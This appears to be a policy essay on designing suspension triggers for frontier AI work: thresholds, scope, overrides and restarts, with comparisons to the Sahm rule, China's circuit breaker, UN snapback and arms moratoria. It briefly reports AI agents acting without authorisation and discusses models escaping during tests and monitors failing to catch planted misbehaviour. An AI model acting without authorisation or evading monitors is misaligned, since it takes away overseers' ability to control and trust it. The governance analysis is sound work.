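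Claudia Sahm was right to doubt her recession rule when it was triggered in 2024. Michaillat, writing in 2026, treats that slowdown as a false alarm. Congress had not adopted Sahm's proposal to tie automatic stimulus payments to the rule, which would have paid out 0.7% of GDP, or roughly $200 billion at the time.

The timing of the alarm also depended on tiny differences in the data. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, put the indicator at 0.49 in July and 0.54 in August. Employ America, a research group that studies labour markets, questioned whether it mattered that the indicator had crossed 0.50 only after rounding. The difference hardly matters for judging the economy, but a binding rule needs to specify the rounding because people will argue about it when a reading is this close.

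### How much a good record proves

Sahm chose the threshold because it fitted the six recessions, so the rule's success in catching all six is weaker evidence than it seems. Even if she had fixed the threshold before looking at any of the data, a rule that misses 39% of recessions would still have a 5% chance of catching six in a row. Employ America objected more broadly that the 11 American recessions since the Second World War are too few to support a credible statistical rule, especially as the economy has changed so much.

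The rule did worse in other countries. OECD economists tested it in 32 mostly rich countries, choosing for each the threshold that best balanced false alarms against misses. Japan's threshold was only 0.1 points. *Can we predict recessions using only unemployment data* (2026) reports that 37% of the alarms were false and that the rule missed 31% of recessions. These figures already exclude repeated alarms, counting only the first after at least six months without one.

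Back-tests can also overstate a rule's accuracy by using data that nobody had at the time. In 2024 some commentators favoured a version of the Sahm rule with a threshold of 0.3 points. Econbrowser, an economics blog, pointed out that a graph supporting it had apparently used revised figures. On the figures available at the time, that version gave three false alarms.

To find a rule that would hold up better, Michaillat combined unemployment and job vacancies in 95,832 ways and tried 10,000 thresholds for each. Only 1,028 could identify all 15 American recessions between 1929 and 2025 without a false alarm, and none of them used unemployment alone. To choose among rules that fit the past perfectly, he repeatedly hid the later data, used various methods to pick rules from the earlier data, and scored those rules on the later data. The methods that selected the rules with the quickest warnings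 did worst.

He then simulated using this procedure from 1978 onwards. It signalled all six recessions ahead of the official announcement, by an average of 5.2 months. But the rule the procedure had used since 1995 falsely signalled a recession during the slowdown of 2023–24, even though it had fitted all the earlier data perfectly.

AI developers have much less evidence for setting a threshold. A designer can run a proposed test on older models that turned out to be safe enough and count how many it would have stopped. But there are hardly any confirmed cases of catastrophically dangerous models, so nobody can measure how often the test would miss one. Adjusting the threshold to fit the record would tend to push it too high, because the record contains plenty of false alarms and almost no misses. Designers could partly make up for this by training models to have a dangerous skill, under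 tight security, and checking whether the test catches them.

### When the numbers are guesses

One objection is that nobody knows F, M or the share of models that are dangerous, so a company could choose values that put the threshold wherever it liked. The formula would then make the result look scientific.

But an official who decides case by case has to guess at the same quantities. An official who allows a release despite believing it has a 5% chance of being dangerous implicitly treats a miss as less than 19 times as bad as a false alarm. The official may not realize this, and nobody else can check it. Koessler and colleagues similarly point out that AI companies already decide how much risk is acceptable whenever they release a model. If a company writes its guesses down, other people can at least dispute them before the test results arrive.

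The designer can also check how much an error in the ratio of M to F would matter. If the ratio is wrong by a factor of two in either direction, the average loss in the example rises by less than 10%. A larger error is serious when the test is rough. If M is really 49 times F but the designer assumes 4.9, the cut-off on the rough test moves from 41.5 to 53, and the average loss rises from 1.11 to about 2.6, which is worse than stopping everything. On the precise test, the same error moves the cut-off by only three points and raises the average loss from 0.18 to 0.35. Better measurement therefore also makes the rule less sensitive to errors in the assumed ratio.

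Older industries have not settled on thresholds either. Koessler and colleagues found that most regulators seem to have copied their limits from other industries or countries, and that few had systematically weighed costs against benefits. The acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from one in a million to one in 100 billion. Medical guidelines class a patient's risk of another blood clot as low at 3% or less and high above 30%, but Djulbegovic and colleagues could not tell how those figures were calculated.

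People may also trust a written number more than they should. A suspension trigger still needs one definite threshold, but the designer can publish the assumptions behind it and set dates for reviewing them. Any change should apply only to models that nobody has tested yet. Otherwise, a company that dislikes a result could lower its estimate of M to avoid a suspension.

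## Writing the stop, the override and the restart

Once a reading crosses the threshold, people need to know which work stops, how soon, for how long, who may override the stop, and what would allow the work to restart. If the rule is only that "development pauses", the company must decide for itself whether its engineers may keep using a finished model to write code.

### Which activity stops

An AI developer does at least four things that a rule could stop.

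| Activity | What stopping it prevents | What it leaves running |
|---|---|---|
| Training | The model becomes more capable | Every model that already exists |
| Internal use | The model escapes, damages the company's systems or speeds up work on its successor | Services to customers |
| Release | The public misuses the new model | All the risks inside the company |
| Existing service | Customers go on misusing the model | Any copies of the weights outside the company |

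Stopping a release causes the least disruption because nobody depends on the model yet. But a ban on release does not stop a model from escaping during testing. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), outlined a broader law. According to Diario TI, a Spanish-language technology news site, it would let regulators block training and internal use as well as release.

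In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) prefer a short published list of the supervisor's powers. They would place an independent supervisor inside each laboratory who could stop it from starting a training run above a stated amount of compute, releasing a model above a stated capability level, or letting AI agents work outside a sandbox. A list like this avoids arguments about what the supervisor may do, but it doesn't cover a training run already under way or a model that customers already use.

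The scope can also depend on which indicator crossed its threshold. If a model gives useful advice on biological weapons, the priority is to keep it from the public. But if monitors can no longer detect when it misbehaves, the company's own use of it is as worrying as public use.

Existing service is the hardest to stop, since users have built their work around it. A developer can reduce the disruption by keeping an older, safer model ready and moving users to it. In the earlier worked example, the regulator let an unsafe product run because society would have lost 9 from suspending it and only 8 from the harm it caused. If a fallback model cut the loss from suspension to 5, the regulator would suspend the product, and the firm would know this in advance. But the firm must still stand to lose more than 3 from a suspension, because otherwise it would not spend 3 on safeguards.

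A suspension rule needs a separate provision for testing. The Indian newspaper Business Standard reported that OpenAI's pause in September 2026 covered evaluation as well as training. Pausing tests makes sense if models might escape during them, but it also prevents the company from producing the evidence needed for a restart. The drafters could allow tests to continue on computers with no outside connection.

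### How quickly it stops

The time limit should depend on what an interruption would disrupt. A developer can cut an agent off from outside systems within minutes. The developer can also stop a training run at the next checkpoint, a saved copy from which training can resume, and lose some chip time but little work. A hospital that uses a model to sort scans may need weeks to arrange an alternative.

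Nobody knows whether a company can meet a one-hour limit until it tries. Rosenbacke and colleagues want each laboratory to use its stop or test it under independent observation, and to say so publicly if it has done neither.

A long notice period has a drawback, because developers can use it to speed up their work before the stop. If a developer has 30 days' notice and can double its training speed by moving chips from other work, it can finish 60 days' worth of training before the stop takes effect.

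China's stock-market circuit breaker is an extreme case of people reacting to a stop they could see coming. The CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, lost 45% in three months in 2015, and the regulator hoped a breaker would steady the market. From 1 January 2016, a 5% move from the previous close halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7% move halted it for the rest of the day.

On Monday 4 January, the first trading day under the rule, the index had fallen 5% by 1:12 p.m. and trading halted. Trading resumed at 1:27, and by 1:33 the index was down 7% and the market had closed. On Thursday the index fell 5% within 12 minutes of the opening. After the halt, the loss reached 7% in only one minute, according to the German broadcaster DW, so investors could trade for about 13 minutes that day.

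The regulator suspended the breaker that night. Its spokesman denied that the breaker was the main reason for the slump but said that "the negative effect of the mechanism outweighed its positive effect", according to Fortune's *China suspends market circuit breaker after stock rout* (2016). Shine's *Circuit breaker suspended. Now what?* (2016) reported that Shanghai's main index rose 1.97% the next day, but one day's trading is weak evidence that the suspension helped.

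The prospect of a halt can make people sell earlier. Anyone still holding shares when trading stops cannot sell them if worse news arrives, so if a 5% fall triggers a halt, people have a reason to sell after a 4% fall. Economists call this the magnet effect. In the model in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024), shareholders become less willing to hold shares as a halt approaches, so the price has to drop further to attract buyers, which brings the halt closer still. A circuit breaker in this model can help overall if many people are speculating irrationally, but it can hurt if most are trading to reduce their risks.

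Jian, Zhu and colleagues, in *Intraday price jumps, market liquidity, and the magnet effect of circuit breakers*, looked for the effect in second-by-second prices of Chinese index futures, contracts tied to the share index. As the index fell towards a threshold, sudden price jumps became more likely, especially downward ones. More people wanted to trade immediately, but no more were offering to take the other side. In a comparison period without a breaker, which included a fall large enough to have triggered one, the distance to the threshold made no clear difference. This is fairly good evidence that the breaker was partly responsible, although it covers only four trading days with a breaker.

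Jian and colleagues found no rise in ordinary volatility near the threshold. Chen and colleagues found one in American futures between 2013 and 2020, but their result is harder to interpret because a market that has fallen almost 7% in a day would probably be volatile anyway.

The Chinese thresholds were also close together. After the first halt, anyone who wanted to sell could do so only until the market fell another two percentage points, when it closed for the day. The American rule left 13 points. Analysts told Fortune that the Chinese levels were too low and too close together. Hui Chen, one of the economists behind the model, made a similar point in Vereckey's *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*. He thought China should have set wider thresholds than the United States because Chinese share prices normally swing more, but it had set tighter ones.

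AI developers could have an incentive similar to that of frightened traders, though a handful of companies may not behave like a crowd. A company whose model is just under the threshold might release it before the next test, or start a large training run before a stop can prevent it. Drafters can remove much of the gain from rushing by requiring a new test before each release and by applying the stop to any run begun since the last test. If the rule has several levels, drafters should also space them far enough apart that the response to the first takes effect before the model reaches the second.

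### How long it lasts

A stop can last for a fixed time, until someone meets a condition, or for a short time that someone may extend. A fixed time is the simplest to enforce because it only requires checking the date.

Anthropic adopted a rule of this kind in November 2026. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research on making later models more capable, though it may use it for safety and alignment work. The rule is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable successors with less and less human involvement. Amodei presented the wait as an experiment, not a permanent commitment. He suggested a wait of 60 to 90 days for his proposed law, with an exemption for safety work and the option for a qualified agency to extend the wait. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan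 to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic may lengthen its own wait over time.

A waiting period applies to every new frontier model, so nobody has to show that a particular one is dangerous. This helps because, as Business Standard pointed out, there is no common method for deciding whether a model can safely help train its successor.

Researchers can keep using the old model during a wait, so how much the wait slows research depends on how much better the new model is. As a made-up example, suppose that a company finishes a new model every 120 days, and that its researchers do 1.5 days' work in a day with the old model's help and 2 days' work with the new one's.

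| Wait | Days' worth of work done in 120 days | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 | None |
| 14 days | 233 | 3% |
| 60 days | 210 | 12.5% |
| 90 days | 195 | 19% |

On these figures, a 14-day wait hardly slows the company. It would matter more if AI systems began to replace themselves very quickly. If each model has to wait 14 days before it can help build the next, a year allows at most 26 generations, even if building a model takes no time. A 90-day wait allows only four. Anthropic's rule would therefore limit a runaway process, though 26 generations in a year would still be far more than anyone could examine properly.

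Even with a calendar, someone has to decide which models advance the frontier, when training has finished, and what counts as safety work. A model that improves the company's monitoring software, for example, may also speed up its other research. Anthropic's wait is a company measure, so the company makes these decisions itself. Rosenbacke and colleagues would have an outside supervisor time any such wait, because a laboratory timing itself can start late or stop early.

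A company can also let the 14 days pass without learning anything. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that each laboratory publish in advance what reviewers must complete before the next major step. The list could include particular tests, a review of serious incidents, and uncertainties that someone must resolve or openly accept. They note that OpenAI's engineers noticed unauthorised activity by AI agents in May 2026 but did not understand its wider significance until an audit in July. A 14-day wait would have ended long before the audit.

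A rule can combine a waiting period with a review, so that work resumes only when both are over. If the review takes 40 days, a 14-day wait alone would end about a third of the way through it, and a 60-day wait alone would keep work stopped for 20 days after it ended. A rule that requires both the review and a 14-day minimum would stop work for 40 days. The minimum is still worth having, because a company that writes its own list of checks could write a very short one.

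### What happens if nobody acts

How easy it is to get an override depends on who has to act. In most organisations, a stop requires a decision, so delay and deadlock favour carrying on. Drafters can reverse this, as diplomats did for the United Nations sanctions on Iran.

Resolution 2231 of the UN Security Council endorsed the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme, and it provided for the Council to lift its earlier sanctions. If Iran later broke the agreement, restoring the sanctions would normally have required a new resolution, which Russia, China or any other permanent member could veto. The drafters avoided this with a procedure known as snapback. When a party to the agreement reported a significant breach, the Council had 30 days to vote on a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted. If it did not adopt one, the old sanctions applied again, according to a document circulated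 by the United Nations (2025). Any permanent member could therefore restore the sanctions by vetoing that resolution, but could not use its veto to keep them lifted.

Russia and China accepted this in advance. The vote was unanimous, according to the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015).

France, Germany and Britain used the procedure on 28 August 2025. They offered to postpone the sanctions if Iran gave inspectors access, accounted for its enriched uranium and returned to negotiations, but Iran's response did not satisfy them. On 19 September, a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted won only four of the nine votes it needed. A week later, a Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay also won four. The sanctions returned on the night of 27 September, New York time. Reversing the default decided the vote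 but did not ensure that everyone would comply. Iran, Russia and China called the return of the sanctions invalid.

Snapback is an incomplete suspension trigger because it had no numerical threshold and one country's complaint could start it. The drafters therefore had to be clear about who could complain. In 2020 the United States tried to use the procedure two years after leaving the agreement, and most Council members replied that it no longer had the right. The procedure was also due to expire on 18 October 2025, so the European governments had to give notice by about the middle of September or lose their chance to use it. An expiry date on a trigger can similarly force a decision, whether or not the evidence is ready.

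An AI rule could adopt the same default. Once an outside evaluator reported that a model had crossed the threshold, work would stop on a set date unless a named body voted to let it continue, so the stop would go ahead even if the members could not agree or failed to meet. Thirty days may be much too long to wait when a model could escape or someone could steal it, so the drafters might require the stop first and the vote afterwards.

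### Who may override

The company's chief executive can decide within hours and has the best information, but also has strong reasons to keep going. A board can consider the matter more calmly, yet its members answer to the same shareholders. An independent body has less to lose from a stop, but it is usually slower and depends on the company for much of its information.

Rosenbacke and colleagues try to make stops both fast and independent by dividing the power to impose them. The supervisor inside the laboratory could order a short emergency stop, but only an independent outside body could extend it. The company would have the right to a fast appeal. Every override would be recorded and published, with the reason and the name of the person responsible.

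They don't fix the length of the emergency stop. A three-day stop would limit the damage a mistaken supervisor could do, but work would resume on the fourth day if the independent body did nothing, which is the opposite of the snapback default. This may be reasonable when the supervisor acted on a suspicion. When a measurement has crossed a threshold that everyone agreed on beforehand, there is more reason to keep the work stopped until someone lifts the stop. A rule can use a different default for each case.

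If an appeal automatically suspends the stop, every company will appeal. It is better to keep the stop in force during the appeal and give the appeal body a short deadline to decide.

Publishing names should discourage careless overrides, but it may discourage justified ones too. An official will be blamed by name for wrongly letting a dangerous model run, but may escape notice for wrongly keeping a safe one stopped. Rosenbacke and colleagues recognise that people with too much personal exposure choose whatever is easiest to defend. They would judge officials by whether they considered the evidence properly, not by the outcome. The rule could also require a named official to give reasons for refusing an override.

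They would also record and review the supervisor's decisions not to act. They cite the Swiss bank supervisor, which had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest one, before the bank collapsed in 2023. Three of the four researchers work on tools for reviewing decisions, so they have a stake in such records being kept. The four researchers describe the older institutions they draw on as illustrations, not as evidence that the same arrangements would work for AI.

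### What permits a restart

China's circuit breaker reopened the market after 15 minutes, whether or not anything had improved. A restart based only on time suits a danger that is likely to pass by itself. Dangerous capabilities persist, so a model that can help someone make a weapon in March will still be able to do so in April. Before deployment restarts, the developer has to show that something else has changed.

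What it has to show depends on why the work stopped:

- After a dangerous test result, the developer needs safeguards that outside attackers cannot defeat, or evidence that the test was wrong.
- After an escape or another incident, it needs to find the cause, fix it, and show in an isolated system that the same thing no longer happens.
- After a loss of monitorability, it needs a better reading. The restart threshold should be stricter than the one that caused the stop.

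The last condition prevents work from repeatedly stopping and restarting. Suppose that work stops when monitors catch less than 90% of planted misbehaviour, and that the result varies by two points from one test to the next. If the monitors' true catch rate were 90%, work would keep stopping and restarting by chance. If a restart required 95% on two tests in a row, the developer would have to improve the monitoring first.

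The person who certifies the restart should not be someone whose bonus depends on it. But reviewers without a deadline can turn a temporary stop into a permanent one, and they may prefer to say nothing if they expect blame only for approving a bad model. The rule can set a deadline for them to either approve the restart or list what is still missing. If they miss the deadline, the work stays stopped and the case goes to a named superior.

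The developer can restart in stages. It could resume tests in a sandbox, then allow a few employees to use the model, and release it only after a further review. Each stage produces evidence about the next while the model is still easy to withdraw.

Some models may never meet the conditions, so the drafters should decide in advance how long a developer may keep a suspended model and how securely it must store the weights. Otherwise the developer might keep the weights for years in the hope of better safeguards, and thieves could steal them.

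## Whether governments keep restraints that rivals reject

A government can order a domestic company to stop, but it usually cannot order a rival country to do so. A national suspension of AI would therefore last only as long as the government was willing to hold back while others went ahead. Governments have faced the same choice over weapons and dangerous research. Of five well-known restraints they adopted between 1958 and 2022, three have ended and two have apparently lasted.

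### Giving up weapons that seemed of little use

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon gave up biological weapons without requiring the Soviet Union to do the same. He limited American biological research to defensive work such as immunisation and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of its stocks, according to the text of his statement in Harvard's Meselson Archive. A few months later he also gave up toxin weapons. Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* credits that step to the biologist Matthew Meselson.

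Nixon said that biological weapons had "massive, unpredictable, and potentially uncontrollable consequences", according to the Penn Libraries summary of a study of the decision. The Nixon Foundation's *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2012) claims that the National Security Council "overwhelmingly agreed" that they were unnecessary. The foundation has an interest in Nixon's reputation, and the study describes a divided Pentagon, so there was probably more disagreement than that. The United States also had nuclear weapons to deter an attack. In the same statement, Nixon completely gave up only biological weapons, which most of his advisers thought the country could spare. He kept its chemical weapons and promised only not to use them first.

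The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed the deaths on bad meat. American officials suspected the truth but could not prove it, and they learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed.

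The United States never restarted its programme. For the first decade it had no clear evidence of a Soviet breach. By the time it had proof, the Soviet Union had collapsed, and biological weapons were no more useful to the Americans than before. Ken Alibek, once second in command of the main Soviet biological weapons organisation, later wrote that he and his colleagues did not believe Nixon had ended the American programme. Neither side could inspect the other's laboratories, so the Soviets could not tell a real renunciation from a false one.

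The United States also gave up little with its 2022 pledge on anti-satellite missiles. The pledge covers direct-ascent missiles, which fly up from Earth and hit a satellite without entering orbit. Russia destroyed one of its own satellites with such a missile in November 2021, leaving more than 1,500 pieces of debris large enough to track. In April 2022, Vice President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would not conduct destructive tests of these missiles and called on other countries to make the same commitment (announcement reproduced in HS Today's *New U.S. Commitment on Destructive Direct-Ascent Anti-Satellite Missile Testing Announced*).

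By January 2025, 37 other countries had joined the United States in pledging not to conduct destructive tests of direct-ascent anti-satellite missiles, according to Secure World Foundation's *Continuing the Destructive DA-ASAT Missile Test Moratorium*. Russia and China voted against the idea when the UN General Assembly endorsed it in December 2022 by 155 votes to 9, with 9 abstentions.

The pledge stated openly what had been "implicit U.S. policy since 2008", as SatNews' *Secure World Foundation Applauds U.S. Government Policy Regarding ASAT Testing* (2022) reported. It is also narrow. The Carnegie Endowment (2022) pointed out that the wording still permits tests against simulated targets, and Secure World Foundation notes that the United States may still develop anti-satellite weapons and use them in a war. The country already has missile-defence interceptors that can destroy satellites,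 and one destroyed a failed American spy satellite in 2008 (Brett, *US Direct Ascent Anti-satellite Testing Fact Sheet*, 2026).

Even a country that wants anti-satellite weapons gains little from destroying a satellite to demonstrate them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Debris-Creating Anti-Satellite Tests Score Low on Strategic and Military Benefits* explains that the debris endangers the tester's own satellites, and that rivals already know roughly what its interceptors can do. Satellites follow predictable paths, which makes them easier to hit than an incoming warhead, so a country can check its equipment in ordinary missile-defence tests.

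Some Republicans objected to the pledge anyway. Representative Doug Lamborn said it would give China and Russia more opportunities to threaten American satellites, according to C4ISRNET's *US to encourage other nations to join ban on anti-satellite weapons testing* (2022). His objection is weaker because the pledge did not take a weapon away from American forces.

The Trump administration appears to have neither withdrawn nor explicitly reaffirmed the pledge. The *U.S. Statement* (2025), delivered to a UN committee that June, called on all states to refrain from destructive tests. Since then, the competition has moved to weapons that the pledge does not cover. WYSO's *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons* (2026) reported that the Air Force secretary confirmed for the first time in September 2026 that the United States had weapons in orbit.

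The Pentagon later confirmed that China had tested a space weapon in late October. President Trump responded that the United States was "also testing a lot of things in space", according to CBS News' *Pentagon confirms China tested a space weapon*. Reuters' sources said the Chinese test had left no dangerous debris, and it is unclear whether the weapon hit anything (IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Says China Tested Space Weapon in Low-Earth Orbit*). None of this appears to break the American pledge, which was meant to prevent only one kind of test that creates a lot of debris.

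### Nuclear tests

The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all had military reasons to keep testing nuclear weapons in 1958. That August, Western and Soviet experts concluded that a test ban could be supervised. Eisenhower (1958), in *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, called this "a most important conclusion", especially because the Soviet experts agreed with it. He offered to suspend American tests for a year from the start of negotiations, which began on 31 October.

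The Soviet Union exploded two more bombs in the first days of November. Eisenhower replied in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* that this freed the United States from any obligation. But he continued the suspension "for the time being" and warned that he would have to reconsider if the Soviet Union did not soon stop as well. The Soviet Union then stopped testing. A rule that restarted American testing automatically after any Soviet test would have ended the moratorium within a week.

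Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* reported that the nuclear test moratorium had delayed the development of smaller warheads, including one for the second generation of the Minuteman missile. The Joint Chiefs of Staff had concerns about extending the moratorium, according to a list of documents in the U.S. State Department's *Arms Control and Disarmament*.

Confidence in monitoring also fell. At a meeting in late 1959, Secretary of State Christian Herter said the experts had based their estimate of how well the proposed system could detect underground tests largely on a single explosion (U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Meeting*). That December the physicist Harold Brown reported from the talks that foolproof detection was impossible and recommended that the United States resume testing.

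On 29 December 1959, Eisenhower announced in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium* that the suspension of weapons tests would expire two days later. The United States would then be "free to resume" testing but would give notice first. Meanwhile, it would continue weapons research and laboratory experiments. According to *Time*, the administration planned to move quietly towards new tests in 1960 unless the Russians made meaningful concessions.

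But the United States did not test for another 20 months. Negotiations continued, and President Kennedy kept the suspension in place after he took office in January 1961. France, which had never joined the suspension, exploded its first bomb in the Algerian desert in February 1960 and three more by the following April. The United States did not treat an ally's tests as a reason to resume, but the Soviet Union complained that France was helping the Western side.

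At the end of August 1961, the Soviet government announced that it would resume nuclear testing, and it exploded a bomb on 1 September. It set off more than 50 in just over two months, including the largest ever tested. The United States resumed underground tests on 15 September but was not ready for a large series in the atmosphere until the following April. The Soviet Union gained this lead by preparing in secret while it was still negotiating.

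The moratorium on nuclear tests lasted almost three years. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to ban tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where they were hardest to detect.

### Landmines

The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty prohibits countries from making, keeping, using or transferring anti-personnel mines. Russia never joined, and neither did the United States, China, India or Israel, according to ASIL, an association of international lawyers. Lithuania, Estonia and Latvia joined between 2003 and 2005, and Finland and Poland in 2012, so all five gave up a weapon that Russia, their most likely enemy, kept.

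On 18 March 2025, the defence ministers of Poland and the Baltic states recommended leaving the Mine Ban Treaty because of the growing threat from Russia and Belarus (Liang, 2025, *Poland, Baltic States to Exit Landmine Ban Treaty*). The Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February. *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* (Abramson, 2026) described this as the largest number of exits from a humanitarian disarmament treaty.

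Russia never joined the treaty. After it invaded Ukraine in 2022, its neighbours thought they were more likely to need the mines, so the ban became a greater disadvantage to them. Finland had probably felt this disadvantage from the start. Its army had long relied on mines to defend the Russian border, which is one reason Finland did not join until 13 years after the treaty took effect. It then kept the ban for 14 years.

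Human Rights Watch's *Five European States Withdraw from Mine Ban Treaty* (2025) argues that the withdrawals needlessly endanger civilians. Mines harm soldiers and children alike, and they can stay in the ground for decades after a war. A country that lays them along its border puts many of its own people at risk, so the ban had some value to its members even though Russia ignored it.

Governments that leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines need time to get the weapon back. Poland had destroyed its whole stockpile by 2016, according to Sandboxx's *Poland withdraws from anti-personnel mine treaty in response to Russian aggression*. Lithuania was due to begin official talks on buying or making mines only after its withdrawal took effect (The Baltic Times' *Lithuania formally withdraws from Ottawa Convention* (2025)). Finland planned to start training conscripts with mines during 2026,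 according to Euromaidan Press' *Ban lifted*.

The treaty also gives a country that fears war a reason to leave early. Withdrawal takes six months, and a country at war when that period ends remains bound until the war is over. This stops members from abandoning the ban during a war, when they are most tempted to. But a government that thinks it might need mines has to leave in peacetime, so it may withdraw over a war that never happens.

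### A pause in research funding

The American pause on gain-of-function research, which gives a virus or other pathogen new abilities, belongs in the comparison because research that stops in one country can continue in another. However, the pause did not concern a weapon, and no rival government had openly rejected it. Two groups made headlines in 2012 for altering a bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, and flu researchers stopped such work for about a year (Akst, in *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research*).

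The government announced its own pause on 17 October 2014, after a series of safety incidents at federal laboratories. It stopped funding projects that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or better at spreading among them through the air, according to NIH's *Funding Pause for Certain Types of Gain-of-Function Research Projects*. Researchers with other funding, including those abroad, could continue.

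Officials had always intended the pause on gain-of-function research to last until they had written a new policy. They lifted it on 19 December 2017, when a framework for reviewing such projects was ready. Some experts thought the framework left important questions open, such as how scientists should publish their results, according to CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a new suspension of federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written another policy.

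The later framework covered very little work. ASPR's *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework* lists four projects that officials had reviewed. The pause had applied to two of them, and their researchers had used the money for other work under the same grants.

How much a funding pause stops depends on how officials define the research. *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show*, an article by the campaign group U.S. Right to Know, reports that a committee at the National Institutes of Health judged that experiments in Wuhan fell outside the pause. Some of the hybrid viruses made there later proved more harmful to mice carrying human genes. Critics say the experiments should have counted as gain-of-function research, while American health officials say they did not meet the definition.

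### What the lasting restraints had in common

| Restraint | Value of what the government gave up | Could it see what rivals did? | Cost of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons, 1969 | Low for a country with nuclear weapons | Hardly at all for 20 years | Low | Kept for more than 55 years |
| Destructive anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Yes, because the debris is easy to track | Low | Apparently kept so far |
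| Nuclear tests, 1958 | High | Large tests yes, preparations and small underground tests no | High | Ended after almost three years, when a rival resumed |
| Landmines, 2003–12 | Higher after 2022 | Yes | High if war came soon | Ended after 14 to 22 years |
| Gain-of-function funding, 2014 | Disputed | Only partly | High for the researchers, unclear for the country | Ended as planned after three years |

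The two restraints that lasted both concerned things the government had little use for. This reasoning may be circular, because people may call a weapon useless once they have given it up. But in both cases, some of the evidence predates the decision. Nixon's advisers had reviewed biological weapons before he renounced them, and the United States had not destroyed a satellite for 14 years when it promised not to do so in tests.

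Monitoring rivals does not reliably preserve a restraint. The United States kept its ban on biological weapons partly because it could not see the Soviet programme. Russia's neighbours saw what Russia was doing with mines and left the mine ban treaty. Good monitoring helps most when each side will hold back only if the other does. Suspicion that the Soviet Union was testing in secret made the nuclear test moratorium harder to defend in Washington, even without proof.

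The risk of waiting depends on how quickly a government could catch up. The United States needed seven months to prepare a large series of atmospheric tests after the Soviet Union resumed testing. It might have held back at less risk if it had kept a test series ready, although the Soviet Union could have taken those preparations as a sign that the Americans were about to break the moratorium.

A suspension of advanced AI would resemble the nuclear moratorium more than either of the restraints that lasted. Governments want the most capable models for military and commercial reasons, and a country that fell behind could find it hard to catch up. A large data centre is hard to hide, but outsiders cannot easily tell what people are training inside it. The American record on biological weapons is therefore weak evidence that a government would keep an AI suspension while its rivals carried on.

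No government in these cases made what it considered a large sacrifice by holding back for many years while its main rival openly went ahead. Finland comes closest, but it left when war seemed more likely. During the nuclear moratorium, the main rival also held back, except in the first few days.

### How much five cases can prove

Even in a random sample, two successes out of five would be consistent with a true success rate of anywhere from about 5% to 85%, and these five cases are not a random sample. Governments tend to renounce things they can do without, so the restraints they adopt are probably easier to keep than the ones they refuse. Failures also attract more attention than successes, as they do with regulators' decisions.

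The departure rate from the landmine treaty depends heavily on which countries one counts. According to ASIL, 164 had ratified it, and five of them left, or about 3%. Most of the others do not have a powerful and hostile neighbour outside the treaty. Of the six NATO members that have a land border with Russia, five decided to leave in 2025 and only Norway chose to stay, so the departure rate in that group is 83%.

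For an AI suspension, the second figure is more relevant, because the countries that would have to hold back compete directly with each other. But it covers six neighbours responding to the same war, and several of them planned their exits together, so it is little more than one observation. A better estimate would require a list of restraints that governments considered, including those they rejected. Researchers would need to judge the value of each restraint from documents written before the decision, so that the outcome could not influence them.

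## Whether firms keep restraints that rivals reject

Restraint usually hurts companies sooner than it hurts governments, because customers can switch to a rival within days. Companies may also gain more from restraint, since a reputation for care can attract customers and recruits. Researchers have measured the results in the American chemical industry, where some companies accepted a common code and most of their competitors did not.

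### The chemical industry's code

In 1984 an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. In October 1989 the industry's main trade association created a programme called Responsible Care and made it a condition of membership.

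Members agreed to ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 recommended practices. The codes told a company to keep reducing its waste but didn't say by how much, so it could comply by using less office paper or by redesigning a production process. Each company assessed its own progress every year. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it expelled nobody for at least the first decade.

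*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether members cut their pollution faster than other chemical companies. It used the government's register of toxic emissions, which covered 3,606 plants owned by about 1,500 companies between 1987 and 1996. Only 130 of these companies were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but they were large and owned about a third of the plants.

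King and Lenox weighted 246 chemicals by how dangerous they are, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They then estimated how much a plant of a given size would normally emit in each year and each branch of the industry. A plant's score was the gap between that estimate and its actual emissions, and a company's score was the average of its plants' scores, weighted by plant size.

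Companies that polluted more than expected were more likely to belong to the programme, and members improved more slowly than non-members. The second result was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, but that test depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990. King and Lenox were therefore cautious about claiming that the programme did harm, and more confident that it had not sped up improvement.

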